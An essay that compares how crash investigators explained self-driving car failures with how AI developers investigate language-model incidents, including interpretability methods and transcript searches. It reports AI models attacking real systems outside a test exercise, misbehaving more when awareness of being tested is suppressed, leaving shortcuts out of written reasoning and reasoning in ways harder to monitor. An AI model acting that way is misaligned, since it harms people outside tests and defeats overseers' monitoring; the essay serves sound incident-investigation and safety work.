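The Uber crash in Tempe is the best evidence that investigators can explain a crash in more depth when they can read the system's intermediate steps. The NTSB could trace how the software's classification of the pedestrian led it to withhold braking.

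The Delray Beach crash counts against this reason. The Tesla in that crash also had readable steps: a detection by the camera, a detection by the radar and a rule that compared them. But the NTSB published only one sentence from Tesla about what the vision software had detected. Readable steps help investigators only if somebody records them and lets investigators see the records.

OpenAI's account of the goblins shows that there are other ways to find a cause. The company counted words and compared scores, without reading any step inside the network. It explained how training had encouraged the habit, but not how the network came to write "goblin" in a particular reply. An explanation of a particular reply would be the equivalent of the Tempe timeline.

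The two BlueCruise crashes are the best evidence that complete logs help investigators explain a crash. Investigators learned more about the Philadelphia crash, where a module had recorded what the forward sensors detected, than about the other.

At Tempe, investigators could also check part of Uber's log against data from the Volvo's own control modules, which had stored between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. The NTSB confirmed that the two records agreed on the car's motion. Investigators had no second record of the labels, because the Volvo systems that might have detected a pedestrian were off and had recorded nothing.

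The attack by Mythos 5 suggests that complete logs are not enough for a deep explanation. AISI had the model's commands and its full written reasoning but still could not say how the network had produced the attack.

Anthropic had far more text when it looked for other cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts, from runs that also had internet access, that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A search like this works well for finding out what models did and how often, but it doesn't explain why they did it.

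A company that has kept a language model, its settings and the exact input can run the input through the model again and store every number the model computes. Apart from small rounding differences, this would record the whole computation, which no transcript does. But nobody can read those numbers directly, whereas Uber's log used four labels that engineers had chosen because people understood them.

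### Legal powers and single events

The explanation of the Tempe crash goes deep partly because the NTSB is independent and has legal powers to investigate. This mattered mainly for the findings about how Uber staffed its cars and supervised its operators, which a company writing about itself would have had good reason to leave out.

Independence and legal powers do not always produce a full explanation. The NTSB had the same independence and powers in Mountain View, but it could not find the exact reason for the steering error. Investigators can subpoena records, but finding a bug in code takes people who can run it. Anthropic had no outside investigator for the faults in the code that served Claude, but it traced one of them to a single method of sorting tokens.

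The comparison is a little unfair to the NTSB, because it lost the help of Tesla's engineers when it removed the company as a party to the Mountain View investigation. It might have learned more about that crash if it had had the engineers' cooperation as well as its legal powers.

An investigator's independence affects an explanation's credibility more than its depth. xAI's account of Grok's instructions may be correct, but outsiders have only the company's word for the results of its ablations.

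Outside review can also make the facts more complete. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic says its agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides extend it. These terms seem broader than the ones OpenAI set for the Hugging Face inquiry, but METR has them because Anthropic agreed to them.

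The last possible reason for the difference is that the Tempe crash was a single physical event with a clear outcome. Every line of the timeline leads up to one impact, and anyone can ask whether each rule made that impact more likely. GPT-4o's flattery was a matter of degree, spread over a great many conversations, so OpenAI had no such moment to work back from.

Yet the overlapping faults in serving Claude were even more confusing, and Anthropic still explained at least one of them in detail. The Mountain View crash was a single event with a clear outcome, but it was not fully explained.

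Repeated incidents may do more than a single dramatic one to explain how a learned component behaves. OpenAI could connect the goblins to one personality because they appeared often enough to be counted. In the British test, Anthropic also reports, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, so someone who had seen only one of the other 34 would have found nothing to investigate.

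### Cars or components

All four conditions help, but the kind of component involved separates the deep explanations from the shallow ones better than any of them. The explanations that let an engineer predict the effect of a repair concern rules and code that people wrote, such as Uber's braking delay, the cruise control that sped up at Culver City, and the method that dropped Claude's most probable tokens.

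The NTSB did not explain learned components. It never found out why Uber's classifier changed its label, why Tesla's software mispredicted the lane at Mountain View, or why the Ford in Philadelphia detected a stopped car so late. This is a serious objection to the premise that crash reports explain more than reports on language models, which also leave learned components unexplained. If we compare only written code, Anthropic's account of its compiler bug is about as deep as the NTSB's account of Uber's brakes.

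The language-model reports arguably explain learned behaviour in more depth than the crash reports do. OpenAI identified a reward that encouraged the goblins. Google compared two training runs, and AISI measured how facts and a direct order affected the attack rate. The published crash reports contain no comparable experiment on the software that detected vehicles, pedestrians or lanes. Uber's replay came closest, but Uber had changed several things in the software at once.

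The objection is mostly right, but the investigations still differ in how much they left unexplained. At Tempe, the unexplained part was the step from laser reflections to one of only four labels. An investigator who didn't know why the classifier chose "other" could still use Uber's rules to work out much of what the car would have done if the label had been "pedestrian". She could also recommend a repair that would help regardless of what had confused the classifier, such as keeping an object's history when its label changes.

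A language model produces a readable token at every step, but that token goes straight back into the same network, so no written rule determines what it leads to.

The replays of Mythos 5's attack give an idea of how much harder this makes an investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues had 16 clarifications that they could add to the model's summary in any combination, which made 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible summaries. Each would have needed many runs because the model's behaviour varies. They sampled 225 runs per model. Their results are informative about that incident, but they don't cover every combination or every other way of wording the same facts. By contrast, investigators of the Tempe crash had only four labels to check at a given moment.

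The readable steps in Uber's software had a drawback, because the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. A network that processed all her positions at once might have avoided her. If it had hit her anyway, the NTSB would have had less evidence to explain why.

Engineers decide where these boundaries go, and they can add them around a language model even though developers of end-to-end driving software remove them from cars. Mythos 5 acted on the outside world through commands, so ordinary software could have blocked any connection to a computer outside the exercise. That block would have protected the maintainer whatever the model wrote about who was real, and it would have given investigators a rule to inspect. UK AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

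### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks, looking for steps that people can read even though engineers wrote none. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a small number of "features". People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as computer code or expressions of distress.

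To investigate a failure, researchers run the transcript through the model again and look for features that were active at the important moment. They strengthen or weaken a feature and check whether the behaviour changes. Without this intervention, they would know only that the feature was active, much as an investigator might know that it was dark at Tempe but not whether the darkness affected the classifier.

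*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin." Features for Texas were active between the question and the answer. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento."

Much like one of Uber's labels, the Texas features were an intermediate result that people could read, and replacing them had a predictable effect. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were far shorter than the record of an AI agent's work.

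Another Anthropic experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is closer to what an incident investigator needs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about one research team's change of direction, presents it as an influential case study. In tests for misbehaviour, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with the idea of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

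That is evidence that the suspicion had been preventing some of the misbehaviour. But suppressing activity can disturb other things a network does, so researchers also need to suppress unrelated activity by a similar amount and compare the results. AISI could not determine whether suspicion had the same effect in the Claude models released after Mythos 5, because it had only their actions and their text.

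Long transcripts make this work much harder. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features concern only syntax or word choice. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging activity over a whole conversation turn before looking for features.

In one example, a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. It answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. The averaged feature is more useful to someone looking for errors, but it doesn't explain why the model chose 95.

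The averages also lost detail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well each set of features could identify a turn among ten, the averaged features scored 74 per cent and the ordinary ones 95 per cent. But it rated the averaged features as the better full description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

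Anthropic's May 2026 update reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model. That could help investigators decide which features to test first.

With so many features to choose from, an investigator can easily find a convincing explanation that is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance.

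Some interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, have likewise produced plausible explanations for untrained networks, whose weights are still random and which have no learned behaviour to explain. The danger of accepting a false explanation is greatest after an incident, when investigators already have a suspicion. If a transcript yields 100,000 feature activations and one in a thousand looks significant by chance, investigators will have about 100 false leads, one of which may well have a name like "deception". Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations and stating how uncertain it is.

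Two leading research teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described the Google DeepMind team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but a complete account has proven difficult. The team now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

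That work includes finding the root causes of incidents, and Lindsey gives Anthropic's own assessments of the break-ins and the British test as examples. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved more practical than a complete account, and Anthropic uses them in its production monitors. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

An incident investigator may not need a complete account of the network, because answering a narrow question can be enough. In AISI's replays, an order not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5, but not always. Researchers with access to the network could produce several hundred more runs and look for features that differed beforehand between runs where the model stopped and runs where it went on. They could then suppress those features in new runs and check whether the attack rate fell. They would learn something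 about why the order sometimes failed without having to explain the rest of the network.

### Written reasoning as a log

Until such methods improve, investigators will rely heavily on what models write about their own reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues call this text crucial to understanding the Mythos 5 incident at all, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify it.

A written rule connected each of Uber's labels to a predicted path, but nothing guarantees that a model's written reasoning affects what it does. The reasoning may omit something that affected the model's behaviour, or include a reason that had no effect on it.

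The reasons seem to be somewhat informative. In the institute's simulated exercises, GPT-5.5 mostly said it held back because of practical obstacles, and OpenAI's more capable later models attacked more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think GPT-5.5's reasons may partly explain why the later models attacked more, although the models probably differ in other ways too.

Other results from the same exercises show how much the text may leave out. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test as at least part of the purpose in 45 per cent of its answers. The question may have prompted the idea, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had suspected a test without writing it down. But an investigator should not conclude that a suspicion played no part just because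 the text doesn't mention it.

Models also often contradicted themselves, writing in one part of a transcript that the internet services they were using were real and in another that they were simulated. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 took a valid security certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In another, it decided that the certificate was simulated too. If both statements appear in one transcript, a reader can't tell from the text alone which of them, if either, affected the next command.

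Training can make the record worse, as it did in Google's run with the misplaced penalty. Even at the start of that run, about one in nine shortcuts was missing from the text.

More capable models may leave less text to examine. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

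Written reasoning is still a good source of ideas to test. For example, most of Mythos 5's written arguments that the maintainer was simulated included the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence. Researchers could rerun the replay with every trace of that file removed. If the attack rate stayed the same, the file was probably not causing the attacks, even if it appeared often in the reasoning.
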